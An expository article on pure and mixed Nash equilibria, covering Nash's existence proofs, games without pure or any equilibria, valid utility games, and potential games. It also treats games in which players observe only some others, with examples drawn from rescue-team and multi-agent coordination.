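# Pure and Mixed Nash Equilibria When Players See Only Some of the Others' Actions

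## What are pure and mixed equilibria, and what does it mean to see only some of the other players?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Its most widely used notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot used the idea in 1838 for firms deciding how much to produce, and the mathematician John Nash later gave it its general form. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) takes little more than a page to define the equilibrium and prove that one exists. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives a simpler proof and worked examples.

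An equilibrium is pure if every player takes one definite action, and mixed if players may choose at random with fixed probabilities. The standard theory lets a player's reward depend on what everybody does, but often a player can take account of only some of the others. In *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, Collins, Hill and Brown (2026) consider teams of autonomous aircraft in a disaster zone with damaged communications, where each aircraft must pick a task while knowing the choices of only some teammates. Whether an equilibrium still exists in such cases, and whether it is pure, depends on how each player accounts for those they cannot see.

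### Games, best responses and pure equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, numbered 1 to n, and each player i has a finite set of actions Aᵢ. An action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one action for each player. Each player i has a utility function Uᵢ that assigns a number to every profile, and prefers profiles with higher numbers. Game theorists also write a profile as (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i.

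A best response is an action that gives player i the highest utility available while the actions of the others stay fixed. A pure equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the rest:

Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative action bᵢ in Aᵢ.

Suppose two rescue teams each choose one of two sites. Three people are stranded at the north site and two at the south site, and one team can rescue everyone at a site. Each team's utility is the number of people who would have stayed stranded without it. The table lists team 1's utility first, then team 2's.

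| | Team 2 goes north | Team 2 goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 goes north | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Team 1 goes south | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both teams go to the same site, each gets 0 because one of the trips was unnecessary. Team 1 going north and team 2 going south is a pure equilibrium, since team 1's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it went south instead, and team 2's would fall from 2 to 0 if it went north. The reverse split is also a pure equilibrium. The two profiles in which the teams choose the same site are not equilibria, because either team would gain by switching sites.

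### Mixed strategies and expected utility

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of a bidder who rolls a die and bids $100 on a 1 or 2 and $200 otherwise. The players' random devices are independent, so the probability of a profile is the product of the probabilities of the actions in it. A player's expected utility is the average of their utility over all profiles, weighted by those probabilities. In a mixed equilibrium, no player can raise their expected utility by changing only their own mixed strategy. Choosing an action for certain is a mixed strategy that gives that action probability 1, so every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium.

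To check this definition, it is enough to compare a player's strategy with each pure action, rather than with every one of the infinitely many possible sets of probabilities. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) points out that a player's expected utility is linear in their own probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a pure action. Nash had already drawn the consequence that in equilibrium a player gives positive probability only to best responses, so all the actions they use must yield the same expected utility.

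That rule gives a third equilibrium in the rescue game. If team 2 goes north with probability p, team 1 expects 3(1 − p) from going north and 2p from going south. The two are equal at p = 3/5. By symmetry, when each team goes north with probability 3/5, neither can do better by changing its own strategy, and each expects 1.2. The teams end up at the same site 13 times in 25.

Some games have only a mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the two faces are, the loser would do better by turning their coin over, so no pure equilibrium exists. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, but not that it has a pure one.

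### Welfare, and two meanings of "cooperative"

A welfare function W assigns each profile a number that measures how good the outcome is for the whole group. In the rescue game, W is the number of people brought home: 5 when the teams split up, 3 when both go north and 2 when both go south. Its average in the mixed equilibrium is 3.8. This W is an example of coverage welfare, the sum of the values of all sites where at least one player is present.

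Each team's utility was its marginal contribution to W, which is the welfare of the profile minus the welfare of the same profile without that team. A designer could have chosen other utilities. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) describes the general method, in which an operator assigns utility functions to machines so that the group achieves the operator's objective when each machine selfishly maximises its own utility. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) shows that utilities which differ from the objective can significantly improve the efficiency that the designer can guarantee, compared with the obvious choice of giving every player W itself.

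Writers in this field often call such games cooperative, meaning that the players' utilities serve a common objective. Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, use the word this way for games in which welfare has diminishing returns and the utilities stay within certain bounds. The word also has an older meaning. For Nash, a cooperative game was one in which players communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* likewise ties the term to binding agreements before play, and Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, reserve it for models that start from what groups of players can do jointly. By that older standard the designed games are non-cooperative, since each player maximises their own utility and there are no binding agreements. Hill, Collins and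 Brown (2026), in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, call their games non-cooperative. Here "cooperative" has the designer's meaning, that the utilities serve a common objective.

### What it can mean not to see a player

The rescue game is simultaneous. In Osborne and Rubinstein's definition, each player in such a game chooses once and for all without knowing what any other player has chosen. Strictly speaking, then, no player observes another's action, even in a game that the literature describes as having full information. This raises the question of what a player loses by seeing only some of the others.

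Part of the answer is that an equilibrium is a condition on a profile. It requires each action to be best against what the others in fact do, and leaves open how the player came to know it. A common way to fill that in, which Collins and colleagues mention, is to imagine players who watch one another and keep revising their choices until nobody wants to move. In that story a broken link matters, because a player can no longer react to someone. But the story is incomplete until it specifies what the player puts in place of the missing action. There are three main models:

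- (a) Players compute their utility as if unseen players were absent.
- (b) Players hold beliefs about hidden actions or private facts.
- (c) Moves come in sequence, and some of them stay hidden from later movers.

Model (a) is the one that the literature on designed utilities mostly uses. Let Nᵢ be the set of players whom player i takes into account. The perceived utility of player i is

Ũᵢ(a) = Uᵢ(aᵢ, the actions of the players in Nᵢ, ∅ for everyone else),

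where ∅ means taking no action. Grimsman and colleagues offer two readings of ∅: player i does not know that the others exist, or assumes that they have opted out. The perceived game has these perceived utilities as its payoffs, and an equilibrium under restricted view is simply an equilibrium of the perceived game. Mathematically this is a familiar object. *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (2012) studies games in which a player's utility depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours in a network.

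In the rescue game, if neither team sees the other, each perceives 3 in the north and 2 in the south. Both go north, and welfare is 3. If team 2 sees team 1 but team 1 doesn't see team 2, team 1 still goes north, team 2 goes south, and welfare is 5. The other two equilibria of the original table are gone, because team 1 strictly prefers the north whatever team 2 does.

Instead of treating an unseen player as absent, a player can estimate its own payoff from the range of payoffs that the unseen player could cause. In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) consider rules for doing this, for instance taking the largest, the smallest or the mean. For the rescue teams, the largest gives 3 and 2 for the two sites, the same as treating the unseen team as absent. The mean gives 1.5 and 1. The smallest gives 0 for both sites, so the team has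 no basis for choosing between them. In the paper's three-player example, all of these rules pushed the player towards the same bad action, and the others' best responses then led to an inefficient outcome for the group.

Under model (b) the player knows that the others are there and attaches probabilities to what they may do, or to facts that only they know, such as whether team 2 has a vehicle that can reach the north. Game theorists call games with such private facts Bayesian games. If team 1 believes that team 2 goes north with probability q, it expects 3(1 − q) from the north and 2q from the south, and goes north when q is below 3/5. No value of q reproduces the perceived utilities of model (a), because a payoff of 3 in the north requires q = 0 and a payoff of 2 in the south requires q = 1. To expect both, team 1 would have to believe that team 2 stayed at home, which is false whenever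 team 2 goes anywhere. Ignoring a player is therefore different from being unsure about them, and existence results for one model do not automatically carry over to the other. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which each player observes each neighbour's action only with some probability below one, and finds that its two-action network games then have at most one pure equilibrium.

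In model (c), the players no longer all move at the same time. *Information Patterns and Nash Equilibria in Extensive Games* (Dubey and Kaneko, 1983) treats information as what players know about moves made by others and by chance. The usual way to represent this knowledge is the information set, a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. *Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Partial Observation* (2014) shows how flexible this representation is. A player may observe some players perfectly and the rest not at all, or something in between. For example, a card player may know their own hand, only the number of cards each neighbour holds, and nothing about the next table. If team 2 moves second and sees where team 1 went, it goes to the other site, and team 1, expecting this, takes the north. If team 2 moves second but doesn't see where team 1 went, the game is equivalent to the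 simultaneous one in the table, because moving later doesn't help without information.

### Reading an observation graph

An observation graph has one point per player and an arrow from player j to player i when i takes j's action into account. Under model (a), the graph completely determines the perceived utilities.

*The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization* (Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that makes a good test case. Each of five players chooses between their own site and a single shared site worth 5. The players' own sites are worth 1, 3, 2, 4 and 6, for players 1 to 5 respectively. Welfare is the total value of the sites that have at least one player, and each player's utility is their marginal contribution to welfare. When every player sees all the others, the graph has 20 arrows, one in each direction between every pair of players.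 The table shows what happens when player 4 loses some or all of their arrows.

| Observation graph | Arrows left | Whom player 4 sees | Who sees player 4 | Welfare at the pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 20 | Everyone | Everyone | 17, 18, 19, 20 |
| One-way link between 1 and 4 | 19 | Players 2, 3 and 5 | Everyone | 17, 18, 19 |
| Player 4 blind | 16 | Nobody | Everyone | 17 |
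| Player 4 isolated | 12 | Nobody | Nobody | 14, 15, 16 |

When every player sees all the others, exactly one of players 1 to 4 takes the shared site in any pure equilibrium. Player 5 never takes it because player 5's own site is worth 6. The best equilibrium has a total payoff of 20, with player 1 at the shared site, giving up a site worth only 1. If we delete the arrow from player 1 to player 4, player 4 no longer sees player 1. When player 1 is at the shared site, player 4 thinks it is empty and leaves a site worth 4 for one that seems to be worth 5, so the outcome with a total of 20 is no longer an equilibrium.

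A blind player loses every incoming arrow but keeps the outgoing ones. Blind player 4 compares 5 with 4 and always goes to the shared site, but the others see this and stay where they are. An isolated player loses the outgoing arrows as well. Isolated player 4 makes the same choice, but one of players 1 to 3 thinks the shared site is free and goes there too, leaving their own site empty. Welfare still counts what blind and isolated players actually do; only the perceived utilities have changed. In Grimsman and colleagues' own version, none of players 3, 4 and 5 can see the others' actions. Welfare at the worst pure equilibrium falls from 17 to 15 if they are blind and to 12 if they are isolated.

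Two players can see the same actions but be seen by different players. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) gives a five-player example in which players 1 and 5 both see everyone, but player 4 sees player 1 and not player 5. Players 1 and 5 have the same information but different influence, so a designer may want to assign them different utilities.

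### Why it matters whether an equilibrium is pure

A pure equilibrium is a definite outcome, so a designer can give it to the players as a list of instructions, and anyone can check afterwards whether each player followed theirs. Testing its stability in the five-player game takes only one comparison per player. A mixed equilibrium is a list of probabilities. If a team goes north, an observer can't tell from a single day's rescue whether it chose north with probability 3/5 or with certainty. *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (2019) notes that mixing in games that unfold over time also presupposes that every player has a randomising device whose result the others can objectively verify.

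Whether a pure equilibrium exists also matters to analysts, because much of the work on restricted view measures a design by the welfare at its worst pure equilibrium. Singh and colleagues compute that welfare exactly for any observation graph, but they add that some graphs allow games with no pure equilibrium, and their result is uninformative for those games.

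## Why does every finite game have a mixed equilibrium but not always a pure one?

In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the coins match, and the winner takes one point from the loser. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

None of the four cells is a pure equilibrium, since the loser can raise their payoff from −1 to 1 by turning their coin over. From two heads, player 2 switches to tails and player 1 follows, then player 2 switches back to heads and player 1 follows again, which returns them to two heads.

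Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Player 1 then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads, and player 2 would respond by always showing tails, contradicting q > 1/2. If q were below 1/2, player 1 would always show tails, and player 2 would respond by always showing heads, contradicting q < 1/2. So q must be 1/2 in equilibrium. Player 2 will mix only if heads and tails give the same expected payoff, which requires player 1 to show heads half the time too. Each player then expects 0.

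Each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. Suppose a match on heads paid player 1 three points instead of one, and player 2's payoffs stayed the same. Player 1 would be indifferent when 4q − 1 = 1 − 2q, so player 2 would have to show heads with probability 1/3. Player 1 would still show heads half the time, because that keeps player 2 indifferent.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown point out in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria* that if two actions are both best responses, so is every mixture of them. A player in a mixed equilibrium therefore has no reason to choose the equilibrium probabilities over any others. The lecture slides *Game Theory* (Manea, 2016) accordingly treat a mixed strategy as what the others believe about a player, who need not be deliberately randomising.

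### Nash's theorem and the 1951 proof

Under Nash's theorem, every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one mixed equilibrium. The payoffs can be any real numbers. Nash noted that for two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, the result is equivalent to the "main theorem" in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on games. His theorem went further by covering any number of players and any mixture of common and opposed interests.

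The 1951 proof constructs a function that takes each profile of mixed strategies to a profile of mixed strategies, and shows that the function's fixed points, the profiles it leaves unchanged, are exactly the equilibria. The proof must then show that the function has a fixed point.

A mixed strategy for a player with k actions is a list of k probabilities that add up to 1. With two actions these lists form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. A profile combines one mixed strategy for each player. In matching pennies it is a pair (p, q), where p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads, so the set of all profiles is a square. In any finite game, this set is convex because players can mix, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set also has finitely many dimensions, because each player has finitely many actions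 and there are finitely many players. It is compact, which in finitely many dimensions means that it is bounded and includes its boundary.

**The gains.** Take a profile s in which player i uses action a with probability sᵢ(a). The gain from action a is the amount by which player i would do better by switching to a for certain while the others carry on as before, or zero if the switch would not help:

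gᵢ(a) = max{0, Uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(s)}.

**The map.** Each player adds the gain from each action to its current probability, then divides by the total so that the new numbers again add up to 1:

new sᵢ(a) = (sᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + the sum of all player i's gains).

Suppose both players of matching pennies show heads for certain. Player 1 wins and cannot gain by switching to tails, so player 1's strategy stays the same. Player 2 would gain 2 by switching, so player 2's probability of tails rises to (0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3, and the probability of heads falls to 1/3.

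The new profile changes continuously with the old one. Expected utilities are continuous because they are sums of products of probabilities, and replacing negative numbers with zero preserves continuity. So does the division, because the denominator is always at least 1.

**Brouwer's theorem.** L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a non-empty, convex and compact subset of finite-dimensional Euclidean space to itself has a fixed point. In one dimension, for example, a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself cannot move the left end further left or the right end further right, so there must be some point in the interval that it doesn't move.

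For the square, Daskalakis and Liu (2010), in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, give a proof by colouring. They cut the square into small triangles and give each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which the function moves it. Sperner's lemma guarantees at least one triangle whose corners have three different colours. Because those corners are close together and the function is continuous, it must move them in nearly the same way. But their colours mean that it moves them in conflicting directions, so it can hardly move them at all. Repeating this with ever smaller triangles gives a sequence of points that the function moves less and less. Because the square is compact, some of these points converge to a limit in the square, and the function leaves that limit where it is.

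**At a fixed point, every gain is zero.** Player i's expected utility Uᵢ(s) is a weighted average of what the actions in use would yield. These actions can't all yield more than their average, so player i uses at least one that yields no more than Uᵢ(s), and the gain from that action is zero. The map therefore only divides its probability by 1 plus the sum of player i's gains. At a fixed point this probability stays the same, so the sum must be zero. Since gains are never negative, each of them is zero. No player can then improve by switching to any pure action, so the profile is an equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the map leaves the profile unchanged.

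Nash used the same map to prove a second theorem, that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries. The map applies the same rule to interchangeable players, so it takes symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles, and Brouwer's theorem applies within that smaller set. This explains why the rescue game has a mixed equilibrium. Its two teams are interchangeable, but they go to different sites in both pure equilibria. The symmetric equilibrium must therefore be the mixed one, in which each team goes north with probability 3/5.

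### The 1950 proof through Kakutani's theorem

Nash's earlier proof works with best responses directly. A player may have many best responses to the same profile, so "move to the best response" does not define an ordinary function. Shizuo Kakutani had extended Brouwer's theorem in 1941 to rules that assign a set of points to each point, and Nash credits David Gale with the suggestion to use this extension. Like Brouwer's theorem, Kakutani's requires a convex and compact space. If each assigned set is also non-empty and convex, and the rule has a closed graph, then some point belongs to its own assigned set.

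Here the rule assigns to each profile all the profiles in which every player responds optimally to it. A profile that belongs to the set assigned to it is an equilibrium by definition. The assigned sets are never empty, because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. They are convex because any mixture of best responses is a best response. The rule has a closed graph because expected utility is continuous, so if a sequence of profiles approaches s, and best responses to them approach r, then r is a best response to s.

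In matching pennies, suppose players 1 and 2 play heads with probabilities p and q. Player 1's best response is p = 0 when q is below 1/2, p = 1 when q is above 1/2, and any p from 0 to 1 when q is exactly 1/2. With q on the horizontal axis, the graph of these responses is two flat pieces joined by a vertical one. Player 2's best responses form a similar line that runs the other way, and the two lines cross only at the centre of the square, where p and q are both 1/2. This point lies on the joining pieces of both lines, which exist only because players may mix.

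### Why neither proof works for pure actions

The pure profiles of matching pennies are the four corners of the square of mixed profiles. This set is compact, and every function on it is continuous because its points are isolated, so two of Brouwer's three conditions hold. The third, convexity, fails because the line segment between any two corners contains points outside the set.

A function on a set that is not convex can move every point. If both players switch to their best pure response at the same time, play moves from two heads to heads for player 1 and tails for player 2, then to two tails, then to tails for player 1 and heads for player 2, and then back to two heads. Nash's map does not stay within the corners, since it sends two heads to a profile in which player 2 shows heads with probability 1/3. The map can have a fixed point only if it can reach the middle of the square.

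The same argument doesn't prove that the rescue game has a pure equilibrium either, although the game has two. They exist because of its particular payoffs, since finiteness alone doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium.

### What happens with infinitely many actions

The standard example of a game without any equilibrium goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945. Two players each name a positive whole number, and the player with the larger number wins a point from the other. If they name the same number, both get 0. The game has no pure equilibrium because a player who isn't winning can always name a larger number.

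Wald's game has no mixed equilibrium either. Suppose player 2 draws a number from some probability distribution. The probabilities add up to 1, so there is a number N that player 2 exceeds with probability below 1%, and player 1 can name N + 1 and expect at least 0.98. By choosing a larger N, player 1 can get as close to 1 as they like. In an equilibrium, player 1 would therefore have to expect 1, and so would player 2 by the same argument. This is impossible because their payoffs always add up to 0. Daskalakis and Liu call a profile an ε-approximate equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Wald's game has none for any ε below 1, because in every profile at least one player expects 0 or less and could get nearly 1.

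Compactness fails here. If a player spreads probability evenly over the numbers from 1 to n, the probability of each number shrinks to zero as n grows, so the limit is not a probability distribution. If the rules capped the numbers at 100, both players would name 100, and that would be a pure equilibrium. Any other cap would also give an equilibrium in which both players name the highest allowed number, but that number grows without bound as the cap rises.

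One response is to allow more kinds of mixed strategy. Ordinary probability is countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. If this rule has to hold only for finite lists, a player can use a "distribution" that gives probability 0 to each number and 1 to the set of all numbers. Capraro and Scarsini (2012) show in *Existence of equilibria in countable games* that Wald's game has an equilibrium if players may use such strategies.

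But expected payoffs then become ambiguous. For any fixed number that player 1 names, player 2's number is larger with probability 1, so player 2 is certain to win if the averaging starts with player 2's choice. Starting with player 1's choice makes player 1 certain to win instead. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011) describes this as a symmetric game turning out asymmetric, and proposes a different theory of strategies under which the game is fair. Equilibria exist again, but at this level of generality they predict very little. In *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026), player 1's payoff can be anything from −1 to 1 in the equilibria where both players use these strategies. Only −1, 0 and 1 remain if the equilibrium must also be one that finite games can approximate.

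Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, studies two-player games in which one player wins and the other loses. Such a game has the minimax property if the highest chance of winning that one player can guarantee, at least approximately, equals the lowest chance to which the opponent can hold them. Holzman proves that a game and all its subgames, formed by deleting some of the actions, have this property exactly when none of the subgames is a copy of Wald's larger-number game.

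#### Glicksberg's theorem

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, shows that an infinite game also has a mixed equilibrium if each player's action set is compact and the payoffs are continuous. The action sets must be Hausdorff too, a topological condition that every interval of numbers meets. The space of mixed strategies over infinitely many actions can have infinitely many dimensions, so Kakutani's original theorem no longer applies. Glicksberg extends the theorem to such spaces and then repeats Nash's 1950 argument. Finite games are a special case, since a finite set is compact and every function on it is continuous.

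Compact action sets alone don't guarantee a mixed equilibrium. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* discusses a two-player zero-sum game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The game has no value and therefore no mixed equilibrium. Since its action sets are compact, Glicksberg's theorem implies that its payoffs must be discontinuous somewhere. The paper also warns against treating finite approximations as a safe guide to infinite games, even with only two players.

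Glicksberg's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 1, and the larger number wins. The payoffs jump where one number overtakes the other, but both players picking 1 is still a pure equilibrium.

#### Concave games

Pure equilibria can also follow from a general theorem if the actions themselves form a convex set. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proves that an equilibrium exists when the possible profiles form a convex and compact set, payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is concave in their own action. Concave means that the payoff from an action between two others is at least the corresponding average of their payoffs. An action between two equally good ones is then never worse than either, so a player has no need to randomise. Manea's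 version of the theorem requires only that an action between two others be at least as good as the worse of them.

In Cournot's model of competition, for example, two firms with no costs choose quantities x and y between 0 and 1, and the price is 1 − x − y. The firm that produces x earns x(1 − x − y), which is concave in x, and its best response to y is (1 − y)/2. When both firms produce 1/3, each quantity is a best response to the other, so this is a pure equilibrium.

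Nash's theorem follows from this one if we treat each player's list of probabilities as a single action. The set of these lists is compact, and it is convex because mixing adds the points between separate actions such as heads and tails. Expected utility is linear in a player's own probabilities, and therefore concave. The theorem then gives a pure equilibrium of the game played with probabilities, which is a mixed equilibrium of the original game.

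Rosen also proves that the equilibrium is unique under a stricter form of concavity, which concerns how the players' actions affect one another. It isn't enough for each payoff to be strictly concave in the player's own action. For example, suppose two players pick numbers x and y from 0 to 1 and both receive −(x − y)². Each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own number, but every profile with x = y is an equilibrium.

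### What Nash's theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no method for finding an equilibrium, which can take a great deal of computation. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not locate it, and applying Nash's map repeatedly need not lead there. If matching pennies starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, three applications of the map move the profile from 0.10 to 0.18 away from the equilibrium. Equilibrium probabilities can also be irrational. Nash solved a three-player poker game with only high and low cards and bets of two chips. In its only equilibrium, the player who moves first opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308.

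The theorem also does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. This matters little in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, but in other games the payoffs can differ. In one of Nash's examples, two players have two actions each, and both get 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second action is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing actions alone, so the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee anything about the players' welfare.

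## When does a utility game have a pure equilibrium?

A utility game has a welfare function for the whole group, and each player's utility is tied to it. Whether the game has a pure equilibrium depends on the form of that tie. Suppose for now that every player sees all the others' actions.

### Welfare with diminishing returns

As an example, patrols watch over villages, and welfare is the number of villages that at least one patrol visits. Route 1 passes through villages A and B, route 2 through B and C, and route 3 through C and D. A patrol on route 2 adds two villages if no other patrol is out, one if the only other patrol is on route 1, and none if there are patrols on both routes 1 and 3.

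This welfare function is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. Write f(S) for the welfare that a set S of chosen items produces. Then f is submodular if

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T) whenever T contains all of S and x is not in T.

Coverage welfare always satisfies this. The larger set T covers every village that S covers, so x can't add more new villages to T than to S.

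Returns can also diminish because of chance. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, describe vehicles that each have some probability of eliminating a target. If the target is worth 8 and each vehicle independently has a one-half chance of success, the first vehicle adds 4 to the expected welfare, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1. Welfare is not submodular when it takes two people to lift a beam, because the first person achieves nothing alone and the second adds the whole value.

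### Vetta's three conditions

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, introduced valid utility games and applied them to facility location, traffic routing and auctions. A valid utility game satisfies three conditions:

1. The welfare function W is submodular.
2. Each player's utility is at least their marginal contribution: Uᵢ(a) ≥ W(a) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ), where ∅ means that player i does nothing.
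3. The utilities together do not exceed the welfare: U₁(a) + … + Uₙ(a) ≤ W(a).

Later definitions often also require that welfare never falls when something is added. Grimsman and colleagues require this and also that welfare is zero when nobody does anything, but they note that Vetta's original definition required neither. Without the first condition, the definition also covers cases such as a new facility that costs more to run than it brings in.

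The second condition sets a minimum for each player's utility and the third sets a maximum for the group's total, and the minimums often add up to less than the maximum. If both teams in the rescue game go north, welfare is 3 and neither team's marginal contribution is more than 0. A designer may then divide the 3 units between the teams in any way, or leave some units unassigned. The division may also change from one profile to another, and this freedom can leave the game with no pure equilibrium.

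### Matching pennies as a valid utility game

Two players can each show heads, show tails or stay out. Welfare is 1 if either player shows a coin and 0 if both stay out. If only one player shows a coin, that player receives the whole unit. If both show coins, they play matching pennies for the unit, which player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails | Player 2 stays out |
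|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 stays out | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Welfare is submodular, since the first coin adds 1 and any further coin adds 0, and it never falls when a player joins in. When both players show coins, each has a marginal contribution of 1 − 1 = 0 and receives at least that much. A player who shows a coin alone contributes 1 and receives 1, while a player who stays out contributes and receives 0. In every cell the two payoffs add up to the welfare. The game therefore meets all three of Vetta's conditions, as well as the two that Grimsman and colleagues add.

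None of the nine cells is a pure equilibrium. If both players show coins, the loser gains by turning their coin over. If only one shows a coin, the other can show the winning face and raise their payoff from 0 to 1. If both stay out, either gains by showing a coin. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is still an equilibrium.

Yet eight of the nine cells have a welfare of 1, the highest possible, so the players could keep turning their coins over forever without lowering the group's welfare. Lacking a pure equilibrium is therefore a separate problem from poor welfare, which can also occur at a pure equilibrium.

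Marden and Roughgarden give an example with three sites, where k players at a site produce a welfare of c√k. The constant c is 1 at sites 1 and 2, and √2 − 1, or about 0.41, at site 3. Player 1 chooses between sites 1 and 2, player 2 chooses between sites 2 and 3, and each receives their marginal contribution to welfare. If player 1 is at site 2 and player 2 is at site 3, neither can gain by moving, because player 1 would add 1 at either site and player 2 would add 0.41 at either. The welfare of this pure equilibrium is about 1.41, but it would be 2 with player 1 at site 1 and player 2 at site 2. A valid utility game may have no pure equilibrium, but Vetta proved that even its worst mixed equilibrium has at least half the best possible welfare.

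### Marginal contributions and potential functions

Pure equilibria return if we leave the designer no freedom in the second condition. Suppose each player receives exactly their marginal contribution,

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ).

The second term is the welfare without player i, so it stays the same whatever player i does. When player i alone switches from aᵢ to bᵢ, this term cancels:

Uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

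A player therefore gains as much from a switch as the group does. At a profile that maximises W, no switch can raise welfare, so no player can gain, and the profile is a pure equilibrium. Vetta called these games basic utility games. Fujii (*The power of mediators*, 2025) defines them as valid utility games in which the second condition holds with equality, and credits Vetta with this existence result. In the coin game, if each player received their marginal contribution, both would get 0 whenever both show coins. Neither would have a reason to turn a coin over, and all eight cells with a welfare of 1 would be equilibria.

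Submodularity ensures that the total payments do not exceed the welfare, but the existence argument doesn't use it. If the players join one at a time, the welfare they add sums to W(a). By submodularity, each player adds at least as much when joining a partial group as when joining all the others, so the marginal contributions sum to at most W(a).

In these games W is a potential function, meaning a single function Φ of all the actions that changes by the same amount as a player's utility whenever that player alone switches actions. Every finite game with a potential function has a pure equilibrium. Such a game has finitely many profiles, so Φ reaches its maximum at one of them. If a player could gain by switching there, the switch would raise Φ by the same amount, which is impossible at the maximum.

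A potential also guarantees that players will reach a pure equilibrium if they take turns and move only when they gain. Each such move raises Φ, so play never returns to an earlier profile. Since there are finitely many profiles, play must stop. It can stop only at a profile where no player gains by moving, which is a pure equilibrium.

In the five-player game with one shared site worth 5, suppose all five players start at the shared site, where each contributes nothing. Players 1, 3, 2 and 4 leave in turn for their own sites, and welfare rises from 5 to 6, 8, 11 and 15. Player 5 then leaves the shared site for one worth 6, which raises welfare to 16 and leaves the shared site empty. If player 4 moves next, welfare rises to 17 and play stops. If player 1 moves next instead, play stops with welfare at 20. One-at-a-time improvement always ends at an equilibrium, but which one can depend on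 the order in which players move.

The players must move one at a time. If both rescue teams start in the north and switch at the same time, they both end up in the south, and switching together again takes them back. Improvement can also be slow. The argument rules out only repeated profiles, and with 50 players and two actions each there are about 10¹⁵ profiles. *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) therefore describes potential functions as inefficient proofs of existence.

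### The four-step cycle test

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley's *Potential Games* (1996) gives a way to tell whether a game has a potential without guessing the function. The test takes two players and two actions for each, and keeps everyone else's actions fixed. The first player switches actions, then the second does, then the first switches back, then the second switches back. Each step changes the moving player's utility by some amount. The game has a potential exactly when these four amounts add up to zero for every such cycle.

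In the rescue game, suppose both teams start in the north. Team 1 goes south and gains 2. Team 2 follows and loses 3. Team 1 goes back north and gains 3, and team 2 follows and loses 2. These changes sum to 2 − 3 + 3 − 2 = 0. This is the game's only cycle, so the game has a potential. In the coin game, suppose both coins start on heads and player 2 switches first. The players take turns turning their coins over, and each of the four moves raises the mover's payoff from 0 to 1. The changes sum to 4, so the game has no potential.

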